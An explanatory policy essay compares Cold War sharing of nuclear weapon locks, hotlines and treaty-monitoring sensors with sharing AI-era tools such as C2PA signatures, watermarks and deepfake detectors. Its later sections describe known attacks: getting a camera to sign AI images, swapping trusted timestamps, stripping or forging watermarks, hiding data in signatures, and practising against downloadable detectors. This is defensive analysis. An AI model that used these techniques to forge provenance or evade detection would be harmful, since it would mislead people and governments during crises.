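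When Hecker tried to restart the program in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, would agree only if Washington stated in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to call it legal, but not beneficial. The Chinese insisted on both statements because the Cox report had humiliated their weapons scientists at home, where even friends and relatives seemed to believe the scientists had stolen their achievements. The two countries did work together on civilian sites, including security upgrades at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons laboratories took little part.

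### Pakistan and Russia

Washington debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, first after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests and again after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Many government experts favored offering permissive action links (PALs) because they considered Pakistan's arsenal especially vulnerable to terrorists. The Bush administration withheld the locks and paid for simpler protection, such as night-vision goggles and fences, which did not require anyone to discuss how the weapons worked. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) put the cost at almost $100 million over six years. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, a policy paper, describes the package as training and equipment, and estimates that it made up about 1% of American aid to Pakistan over the period.

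Ding's case ends in 2003, but the spending continued. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts more than $100 million in appropriations between 2001 and 2007. Outsiders can say little about what the money achieved, because the program was highly classified. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007) criticized the *New York Times* for holding back its story on the program for three years. The story, once published, raised the possibility that Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details of its arsenal had made the aid less effective.

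The United States cooperated most closely with Russia. In December 1994, the two countries signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, under which their weapons scientists worked together on protecting warheads. Ding follows the exchange until 2007. One of its projects, TOBOS, developed technology for monitoring warheads, work that required each side to discuss how it stored and handled warheads.

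These scientists already knew each other. In 1988 American and Soviet teams had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of verifying a treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, Los Alamos and its two sister laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts, and Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. He writes that the two sides worked as peers, which was never quite true with China. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45.

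| Ding's case | Technology | Earlier joint work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Idea of a coded switch | Very little | Americans described it openly |
| China, 1990–99 | Advanced PALs | Many visits, few joint projects | China asked and the US refused |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced PALs | Almost none | The US refused but paid for simpler protection |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead security and monitoring | Joint experiments from 1988, laboratory projects from 1992 | More than a decade of cooperation |

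### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistan might have turned down American locks even if Washington had offered them. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a suspicion in Islamabad that American technology could contain a secret "kill switch" to turn off Pakistan's weapons.

Pakistan's suspicion was reasonable, because some American locks do accept codes that disable the weapon, and Pakistan would have had no good way to rule out an extra one. Taking the lock apart would not have settled the matter, because its makers designed it to resist that kind of examination. A lock offered some protection against theft, but a hidden switch could have disabled Pakistan's whole arsenal in a war when it needed the weapons, so even a small chance of such a switch could outweigh the benefit.

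A recipient also has to worry about what it reveals by accepting help. To fit a lock inside a warhead, American engineers would have had to learn how the warhead was built, and Pakistan had reason to fear that Washington might one day try to seize or destroy its weapons. Visiting experts do collect information. Agnew brought rock samples back from Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could study how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 had ties to intelligence work, and Hecker writes that their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

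The simplest answer to both fears is for the recipient to build its own lock. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons carry code locks of Pakistani design. As far as is publicly known, none of the Soviet Union, France, China or Pakistan ever put an American-made lock on its warheads, so any American contribution to their locks was information.

### Other explanations

Political risk, an alternative to Ding's explanation, does not account for why the United States helped some countries more than others. Helping an enemy with its nuclear weapons is hard to defend in public, but the Soviet Union of 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than the China of 1994, and Pakistan was a close partner after 2001. Politics could still matter less directly, since a speech at a university carries little political risk for a president, while a team of engineers working on Chinese warheads could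 carry a great deal. It plainly mattered in the Chinese case, where the Cox report ended a program that scientists on both sides wanted to expand.

The law explains some of what was and wasn't shared. Dawn reported that Washington did not share PALs with Pakistan because of legal restrictions, which is direct evidence that Ding's explanation is incomplete. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also forbids them to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire such weapons. Pakistan counts as one despite having the bomb, because the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only countries that tested one before 1967.

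The NPT's ban on helping others build nuclear weapons did not cover China, which had tested one in 1964. A lock is not a weapon, and helping China secure weapons it already controlled would hardly have transferred control of them. The reason Agnew heard in 1982 was therefore weak, and officials may have cited the treaty to avoid arguing about whether to trust China. The NPT did not stop the exchange with Russia.

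The Atomic Energy Act, the American law that restricts information about nuclear weapons, was in force throughout, so it doesn't explain well why Russia and China got different answers. It helps explain why officials could talk about a coded switch in 1962 but not about the inside of a warhead. Because the law restricts design details most heavily, it most affects the technologies that Ding calls complex, and four cases cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of complexity.

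*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) examines the options of a government facing a new nuclear state. The government can uphold nonproliferation rules in the hope that the state will give up its weapons, attack the state, or help it make the weapons safer. Feaver and Niou note that denying a determined state critical materials makes it more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal. Helping is also risky, because other countries might conclude that they can build a bomb and then get help with it.

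Made-up numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose assistance would cut the yearly risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion in a new nuclear state from 1% to 0.6%, and one more nuclear state would add 2 percentage points of yearly risk, including the risk of deliberate war. Assistance would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of another state going nuclear by more than 20 percentage points (0.4 divided by 2). An increase that large seems unlikely from some training and equipment, but more plausible if the assistance comes with official acceptance of the arsenal. Concern about encouraging proliferation could explain why Pakistan got fences but no locks. It cannot explain the different treatment of Russia and China, because both had been nuclear powers for decades.

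Need is another possible explanation. In 1994 Russia had thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy, and American officials feared that weapons or materials would go missing. Hecker had expected similar turmoil in China's weapons complex but did not find it. Washington therefore had a stronger reason to take risks with Russia than with China, regardless of what the scientists on each side thought of each other.

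### How far to trust Ding's explanation

Hecker's recollections support Ding on one point. American and Russian scientists did experiments together and went on to cooperate on warheads. American and Chinese scientists had many dinners, lectures and tours but few joint projects, and they never cooperated on warheads. Du Xiangwan, a senior official at China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker in 1994 that they were "writing a paper together" and had just finished the introduction.

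But Hecker also gives reasons to doubt that trust among scientists decides whether governments share. Agnew knew the Chinese scientists and wanted to share PALs, and Hecker's colleagues wanted closer work on safety a decade later, but the officials who refused had not been to Lop Nur. Trust between laboratories did little good when the government did not share it, and governments also decide how much contact laboratories may have. Joint work with Russia may have been a sign that Washington was already willing to share, rather than the reason it became willing. Hecker is defending a program he helped to create, so his judgment that it was the correct course deserves some caution, and his account of who refused what is more useful.

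The evidence is also thin. Ding examines four cases with a single state deciding whether to share, and the cases do not all concern the same technology. The Soviet Union learned about a coded switch, China and Pakistan did not receive a lock inside the warhead, and Russia took part in a monitoring project. Nobody knows whether Washington would have given Russia an advanced PAL. Complexity, law, politics and need all varied between cases, and four cases are too few to separate their effects. Ding's account is still the best single guide to the pattern, especially to why the Soviet Union could learn about PALs so easily.

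Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. They had no proof, but Hecker has since found signs that Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated from 1992 onward, much of it on weapons science and little of it on safety. If the guess was right, the American refusal to share PALs did not keep the technology from China and only left the United States knowing less about how China locked its weapons.

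### What carries over to AI

The distinction between ideas and know-how applies to AI better than the lock itself does. A format for signing messages resembles the coded switch of 1962, because a competent engineer can build either from a published description. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is closer to the lock inside the warhead, because it depends on know-how. The giving state can send the test questions, but the receiving state needs practice to get a model to do its best on them and to recognize a misleading result.

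That practice is also what a rival might value most. In Hecker's view, China's weapons scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted any particular secret, because a good way of working stays useful after individual facts go out of date. This supports the critics' fear that sharing tests would strengthen a rival's models, and it complicates proposals to send experts to pass on tacit knowledge.

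RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the PAL precedent: experts should start meeting early, because later cooperation may depend on it, and it may be safer to discuss subjects such as incident reporting than technical matters. The US-China channel announced in September 2026 is close to the second recommendation. Hecker's experience suggests that following the second lesson can make the first harder to follow. The Chinese weapons laboratory had about 20,000 employees in 2004, but only about 100 worked on the subjects Washington had approved, which were protecting nuclear materials and related tasks. By keeping to those subjects, the Americans lost touch with the people who designed the weapons. An incident channel run by diplomats could similarly miss the engineers who train and test AI models.

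Unofficial contacts can fill part of the gap. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes projects that Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts ran from 2014 to 2020, building on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that experts from both countries met again in July 2026, at a training center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. These meetings keep experts acquainted but have not produced shared locks, and AI experts should not expect much more from their own meetings unless governments act on the results.

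The comparison is weakest in what needs protecting. Hecker puts the American arsenal at roughly 5,200 warheads, Russia's at 5,450 and China's at perhaps 600. Each warhead belongs to a government that knows where it is and can fit it with a lock. An AI model is a file, so its owner can put safeguards on one copy but can't control a stolen one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

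The US government could decide by itself what to tell the Soviet Union about PALs because the locks came from its own laboratories. Most powerful AI models, by contrast, belong to companies. Much of the best knowledge about testing them is also in private hands, and a company may refuse to share it for commercial reasons even if its government approves. A government that accepts a test from another country may have little power to make its own developers use it. Companies can, however, deal with each other directly without waiting for a treaty.

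AI tools also go out of date faster than nuclear locks did. A mechanical lock from the early 1960s could still work in 1981 because the bomb it secured had hardly changed. A test written for this year's AI models may be too easy for next year's, and a detector trained on today's fakes may miss newer ones. Recipients therefore need regular updates, so even a simple tool may require the kind of lasting relationship that the United States had with Russia but never had with China.

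The need for updates raises a fear similar to Pakistan's. If a government relies on a detector that runs on a foreign company's servers, the company could turn off the service in the middle of a crisis without having hidden a switch in it. A signing standard avoids most of this danger if the recipient writes its own software and makes its own secret keys.

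## Sharing ways to sign messages and media

Digital signatures are the easiest of these tools to share with a rival. The methods have been public for decades and each user makes its own keys, so neither side has to reveal a secret or trust the other's equipment. But a valid signature does not show that the signed content is true.

### How a signature proves origin and integrity

A sender generates two numbers, a secret key and a matching public key. To sign a message, the sender's computer runs the text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short number called a hash. Changing one letter of the message gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly write a second message with the same hash. The computer then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. The recipient recomputes the hash from the received message and uses the public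 key to check that the signature fits that hash.

RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, does this by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder after a division. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. If the hash of a message is 5, the sender computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as the signature. The recipient computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the message so that its hash became 6, the check would fail. A forger could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the secret key. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are far too large to factor with any publicly known method.

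Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, pointed out in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that integrity also means nobody has repeated or delayed the message. A signature alone does not guarantee that. If an enemy recorded a genuine order to stand down and sent it again a year later, the signature would still be valid. Senders therefore include a date and a serial number in the part they sign.

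Signing a message requires a secret key, although anyone can check the signature without one. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call systems that depend on such secrets brittle, because a thief who copies the key can produce forgeries that pass every check. A state that protects its key poorly could therefore be worse off with signatures than without them, if others came to trust its signed messages and someone then stole the key. Help with signing should include secure hardware for storing keys and training for the people who guard them.

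### How a C2PA record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main standard for provenance records. A camera or an AI image generator that follows it works roughly like this:

1. It computes a hash of the image.
2. It writes down facts about the image, such as when the camera took it or which AI system made it. C2PA calls these assertions.
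3. It gathers the assertions and hashes into a claim and signs the claim with its secret key. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical standard, calls the whole package a manifest.
4. It adds a certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to a particular product or company.
5. A viewer's software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

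Editing the image breaks the match with its hash, and editing the record invalidates the signature. If the authority is not on the list, the signature may still be mathematically valid, but the validator has no basis for accepting that the key belongs to the named signer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guide for developers, describes a second list, of authorities that certify the time of signing.

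*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature does not certify the "semantic truth" of the signed assertions. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, and the record will correctly state that a camera took the picture, even though the scene it shows is fake.

### Watermarks

Anyone can strip a provenance record from a file, and many websites do so by accident. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system. After an AI model makes a picture, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see. A second network, the decoder, can often detect the pattern even after someone has compressed or cropped the picture. By October 2025, Google had marked more than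 ten billion images and video frames this way, but only trusted testers could use the checking service.

A SynthID mark is evidence that an AI system made a picture. A missing mark is only weak evidence that a camera took it, because a forger can use a generator that adds no mark. Detection is also probabilistic. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking methods at a setting where the decoder wrongly reports a mark in one of every 1,000 unmarked images. At that rate, a government that screened 100,000 unmarked photographs would get about 100 false alarms.

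Watermarks are riskier to share than signatures. A public key does not help a forger, but an attacker who has a decoder can keep editing a marked image until the decoder no longer finds the mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends extra safeguards before a decoder is made public. It also warns of "reversal" attacks, in which someone adds a watermark to a real photograph to make it look AI-made. In a crisis, a government could try this to discredit genuine footage of its own troops.

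They prefer to use signed records and watermarks together. If someone strips the signed record from a file, a validator can use an identification number in the watermark to find the original record. But they expect states with advanced hackers to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and databases of known images. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has reason to promote it, so that warning deserves particular weight.

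### Adoption and failures by 2026

Young and colleagues list several devices with C2PA signing built in, including Google's Pixel 10 phone, the Leica M11-P and Nikon's Z6 III. Laws are also pushing adoption. As of January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act required AI companies to put hidden disclosures in generated media from August 2026, large platforms to keep and display provenance data from January 2027, and makers of new cameras to offer it as an option from 2028. The act also aims for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," which Young and colleagues consider technically unachievable.

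Provenance records are often lost before a file reaches the viewer. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes on his blog that sending a C2PA image as a Facebook message removes its record. Keeping the records would cost platforms money, since each one adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file.

The records that survive are less reliable than they look. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, concludes that the standard meets none of its own security goals. For example, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so every validator should have rejected it. Months later, Adobe's validator still called the signature valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned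 the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

The team found other weaknesses in the standard and in the products that use it:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace it and the validator will show the new date.
- The standard lets a camera leave some bytes of a file unprotected. The Pixel 10 Pro put its location data there, and the researchers inserted a false location without breaking the signature.
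- Certificates expire. An image from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.
- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining the source code.

Neal Krawetz, one of the researchers, is a prominent critic of C2PA, but others can try to repeat these specific demonstrations. The researchers criticize how C2PA put the parts together, not the underlying cryptography, and much of their criticism concerns compromises that a public system makes for privacy or convenience. Two governments designing a channel for their own messages could require revocation checks and have the signature cover the time and the whole message. C2PA fixed some of the problems in version 2.3 in January 2026, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining ones.

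### Why partial adoption is weak

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 statements attributed to governments are fake, and forgers can never sign their fakes. If governments sign 10% of the 900 real statements, 810 real ones remain unsigned alongside the 100 fakes. An unsigned statement then has an 11% chance (100 in 910) of being fake, barely higher than the 10% chance before anyone signed anything.

| Share of real statements signed | Unsigned real statements | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned statement is fake |
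|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If a share f of all statements is fake and senders sign a share s of the real ones, the chance that an unsigned statement is fake is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)). Most of the benefit comes when nearly all real statements are signed. If 10% of statements are fake, raising the signed share from 10% to 50% adds seven percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 23. Rarer fakes make the problem harder. If only 1% of statements are fake, an unsigned statement is about as likely to be real as fake even when governments sign 99% of the real ones.

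Even partial adoption immediately helps others recognize a government's genuine messages. Under the same assumptions, a signed statement is certain to be real even if only one government in the world signs anything, so a government can start alone. It has to sign nearly everything, though, if it also wants others to ignore forgeries.

High adoption also makes the few genuine statements that remain unsigned easier to mistake for fakes. In the last row of the table, nine such statements look like probable fakes. They may be the most urgent ones, sent from a backup office after an attack has cut off the usual equipment.

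All this favors starting with a closed channel. Two governments can agree to sign every official crisis message they send each other. The relevant signing rate is then the rate on that channel, which they can bring close to 100% even though nobody can get every camera owner and website to preserve signatures.

### The Washington-Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union built a secure channel in 1963 without revealing their codes to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret one 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. The following June, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on a direct link, which provided for teleprinters, a telegraph circuit through London and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit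 through Tangier.

The United States supplied the cipher machines for Moscow, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM* traces them to STK, a company in Oslo that had developed the model around 1953 for Norway's armed forces and NATO. Each machine combined the message with a tape of random characters. It compared each letter's teleprinter code with the next row of the tape and sent a 1 where the digits differed and a 0 where they matched. For example, a letter coded as 10110 and a tape row of 01101 gave 11011. A machine at the other end with an identical tape reversed the step. An eavesdropper without the tape could not tell which letter 11011 stood for, because any letter could produce 11011 when combined with the right row of tape.

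The secrecy depended entirely on the tapes, so neither side lost anything by letting the other study the machine. The Soviets insisted on making their own tapes. Each government made the tapes for its outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered copies to the terminal in the other capital.

A random tape hides a message but doesn't prove that nobody has altered it. An intruder on the line who knew the exact wording could have changed a 1 to a 0 in the coded text, which would have changed the same digit in the decoded letter. A similar link today would need signatures as well as encryption.

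Operators tested both circuits daily, a useful precaution because accidents cut the cable several times, once when a Finnish farmer plowed it up. The Soviets first used the link officially on June 5, 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, and the two governments exchanged 20 messages during the war. The Americans used it to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean. Nobody can show that these messages prevented a clash, but both governments valued the link enough to upgrade it in the 1970s and again in the 1980s.

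### Sensors on a rival's territory

Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia faced a harder problem than the hotline, where friendly parties controlled both ends. To enforce a ban on nuclear tests, each country would have to place seismometers on the other's territory and receive their readings. The host country feared that the instruments would be used to spy on it, so it wanted to read everything they sent. The monitoring country wanted proof that the host had not altered the readings.

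With an ordinary cipher, the same key encodes and decodes, so a host that could read the data could also forge it. The monitor could hand over each key after the message had gone through, but until then the host would have to trust the monitor. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how separate keys for encoding and decoding solve the problem. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros, and encodes the result with its secret key. The host can use the matching public key to decode and inspect the message before passing it on, but can't encode a false one. A random forgery would have a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of decoding to a message ending in 16 zeros.

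The hardware needed as much care as the mathematics. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes seismometers in a steel tube that engineers would lower into a drill hole and cover with concrete. The device would generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that a government facing evidence of a secret test could not claim that a defector had stolen the key and forged the reading.

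Each side would also suspect the other's equipment of having hidden functions. One answer was for the builder to supply several identical devices and let the other side take some apart. If the builder rigs one device out of ten, and the inspector picks one at random to install and dismantles the other nine, the rigged device has a 10% chance of being installed. Rigging more devices makes it more likely that the inspector will find one, provided the inspector knows what to look for. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) warn in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption do not adequately protect monitoring devices against physical and electronic attacks.

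*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a later design, in which Simmons linked several authentication systems so that each participant had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could produce an undetectable forgery unless all participants conspired, and outside countries could also check the evidence.

### The hidden channel

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces a flaw in this kind of system to an American plan from 1978. Trucks would move 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. Soviet sensors would send signed messages reporting only whether a silo was full or empty, so that Moscow could count the missiles without finding them.

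The signature could carry hidden information. Suppose a sensor has two secret keys, and messages encoded with either one decode correctly with the same public key. American inspectors decode a message, find the text they expected and let it through. Moscow knows both secret keys and works out which one the sensor used, reading the first key as a 0 and the second as a 1. Ten such digits could distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) silos, which would be enough to locate the missiles.

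Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Many signature methods allow one because they mix a new random number into every signature, so a single message can have an enormous number of valid signatures. A sender who wants to hide ten binary digits can try one random number after another until the signature contains them. This takes 1,024 tries on average, which is trivial for a computer.

ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports one reader's doubts about Simmons's account of the treaty background. It also says the US National Security Agency thought the trick would have been easy to prevent in practice. The mathematics holds however Simmons discovered it, and Anderson's remedy is indeed simple. It is to use a method, such as basic RSA, that allows only one valid signature for each message. In the toy example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 32 whose cube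 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

A state that accepts foreign signing software faces the same danger. Software that hid ten bits of a 256-bit secret key in each signature would leak the whole key in 26 messages, and its maker could then forge the state's orders. Pakistan similarly worried that American nuclear locks might contain a kill switch, but a state receiving signing software can protect itself much better by choosing a signing method that leaves no room for hidden data.

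### Rules for a crisis channel

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and content provenance as separate ways to reduce the risk that AI sets off a conflict. A crisis hotline that carries signed messages would combine them, and the Cold War designs suggest four rules for building one.

The algorithms should be open. The hotline stayed secure even though each side knew how the machines worked, and Anderson writes that nuclear agencies came to value public review of their designs more than secrecy. An open method also lets each state write its own software, which avoids some of the difficulty of shipping devices under export rules on cryptography. The two sides also need a plan for changing methods if someone breaks the first.

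Each government should make and keep its own secret keys. The two governments can exchange public keys by hand through their embassies, much as Washington and Moscow exchanged tapes, so they need no outside authority to vouch for the keys. They should also exchange spare public keys in advance, so that either can cancel a stolen key during a crisis and keep talking. Each government should keep its own copy of the list of canceled keys, because asking an outside server about a key could reveal which messages it was checking.

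Both sides should be able to inspect the devices. The simplest way is to buy an ordinary commercial model in quantity, pick the working units at random and take others apart. When equipment operates on a rival's territory, that rival, as host, should see what data leaves the country. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a warhead monitoring system called the Red Box that signs its data and gives it to the host, which reviews the data and forwards it to the monitor.

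The two sides need an agreed procedure for a failed check. Suppose one in 1,000 genuine messages fails because of a damaged file or an expired certificate, while one in 100,000 messages is a forgery. A government that treated every failed check as an attack would then be wrong about 99% of the time. A better rule would be to treat the message as unconfirmed, ask for it again over a second circuit, and not move forces in response until an answer arrives or an agreed time runs out. Daily tests would show operators what an ordinary fault looks like.

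Such a channel can help even with unsigned material. If a video seems to show the Indian prime minister announcing a strike, Pakistan can ask Delhi about it and get a signed denial within minutes. A government that was about to strike would sign the same denial, so the denial is most useful against a forgery by a third party.

### Who controls the trusted list

Billions of people looking at news pictures cannot exchange keys by hand as two governments can, so they depend on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that until recently it maintained this list unofficially and internally. It now runs the list through a conformance program, which had a soft launch in June 2025 (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Raising the bar for trust*). Certificate authorities must meet C2PA's policy to get on the list. Makers of signing products must pass a review and, according to *How to Submit to the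 C2PA Conformance Program*, sign a legal agreement with C2PA. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* objects that although C2PA says it does not judge whether content is trustworthy, it has built a system in which approved authorities decide which signals count as trusted.

Strictness is justified partly because any authority on an ordinary trust list can vouch for any name, so the whole list is only as safe as its worst-guarded member. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority for websites, and issued false certificates for Google that someone used to spy on Iranians. If each of 50 authorities has an independent 0.5% chance per year of such a break-in, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Governments can also abuse the power to vouch for names. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate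 that let the government read their encrypted web traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate.

Exclusion also does serious harm. A government left off the list can still sign its videos, but validators elsewhere will treat them much like unsigned ones. If other governments sign 99% of their genuine statements, viewers will learn that an unsigned statement is probably fake, and the excluded government's real warnings will look like forgeries. Signing through a foreign company would solve this only until the company withdrew its service. Something similar happened to websites in 2022, when Western certificate authorities stopped serving some Russian sites because of sanctions. Russia set up its own authority, but the main Western browsers did not accept its certificates.

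C2PA could avoid much of this conflict by listing a government's authority only for that government's own statements. Website certificates already allow this kind of limit. A break-in at a weak state's authority would then expose only that state to forgery, and Kazakhstan could sign a video of its own president but not of another country's. Governments could also publish their public keys through their embassies, so news organizations and other states could check important statements even if C2PA removed a country from its list.

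## Sharing detectors of AI-made fakes

Most videos that circulate in a crisis carry no digital signature. Detectors can still examine them, and a state can copy the software for others at almost no cost. But detectors often fail on the compressed, reposted footage that people see during a war. A government can use a detector to choose which clips to check first, but relying on one to decide whether an attack is real would be reckless.

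### How detectors work

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers train the network on thousands of clips labeled real or fake until it gives the fakes higher scores. The user then picks a threshold, and the detector flags any clip that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

Many generators enlarge a small internal image or remove noise step by step, which can leave patterns in the fine detail that a camera would not produce. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that search for these patterns and others that measure how a scene changes from frame to frame. A newer type uses a vision-language model, a chatbot-like system that can also process images, to judge whether a scene makes sense and explain the verdict.

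Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If all the fakes in a training set run at 24 frames per second and all the real clips at 30, the network may learn to tell frame rates apart instead of fakes from real clips. It will then score very well on similar clips and be useless on others. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which much of a detector's apparent accuracy came from traces of JPEG compression.

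Analysts also look for physical and biological mistakes, such as shadows that fall in different directions, hands with too many fingers, or lips that stay open during a "b" or a "p". Officials with no technical training can see these mistakes for themselves, but each generation of AI models makes fewer of them.

An analyst can also look for the original of a clip by taking a few still frames and running a reverse image search for earlier copies. If the same scene appeared online six months ago, the clip does not show today's attack. This works on old footage with a false caption, which a detector would correctly classify as real, but not on a video that AI made from scratch, since there is no original to find.

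### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. GenConViT, a free video detector, had an AUC of 0.96 on older test sets and 0.63 on this one. AASIST, a free audio detector, fell from a nearly perfect score to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

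Commercial products did better. The best ones classified 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the video correctly, while the researchers estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right. Background music, which forgers often add, made audio detectors much less accurate. The videos and images all contained faces, so these results are weak evidence of how well detectors work on footage of explosions or missile launches.

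Two tests from 2026 come closer to wartime conditions. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and the generators produced 16,056 fake continuations. Seven older detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public test sets, but their averages on the crisis clips were between 0.44 and 0.57. Models specially trained to spot AI video caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the clips went through a simulation of social media sharing.

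Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors with public code on 10,000 clips, each compressed one to 20 times to imitate reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real clips, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. In a separate check, WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to near chance after five rounds of compression. The benchmark also included real footage with grain, color fringes and unsteady autofocus, because cheap cameras can produce flaws that look like those in AI-generated clips.

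People did no better in the same study. The 225 volunteers labeled 22 of the clips, got about 55% right, and called roughly a third of the real clips fake. The AI specialists among them were no more accurate than the undergraduates.

Liu and colleagues did not test closed commercial products, which may well be more accurate, as they were in 2024. The three tests used different clips, so their figures do not show how fast detectors are becoming less accurate. Still, none of the tests supports relying on a free detector to check a compressed war video.

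Language seems to affect detection less than compression or a new generator does. *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition for audio detectors, analyzed results in 58 languages. On a 100-point score that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms, the five best systems averaged 86.8 in languages with plenty of training recordings and 81.7 in those with fewer than 100 recordings. The winning system's gap was under two points. *BabelFake* (2026) compared five European languages and found none that was consistently the hardest. A recipient with an uncommon language is therefore at a disadvantage, but a good detector can remove much of it.

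### What a recipient needs

Computing power is the easiest requirement to meet, since a single good graphics card can run most of these detectors. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a detector company's paper about its own product, lists 28 audio detectors on a public leaderboard, 11 of which anyone can download. No foreign company can switch off a locally run copy in a crisis, but forgers can download the same detector and practice against it. Commercial services often charge for each file, and because of the fees, Chandra and colleagues ran only the three best products of each kind on their whole collection.

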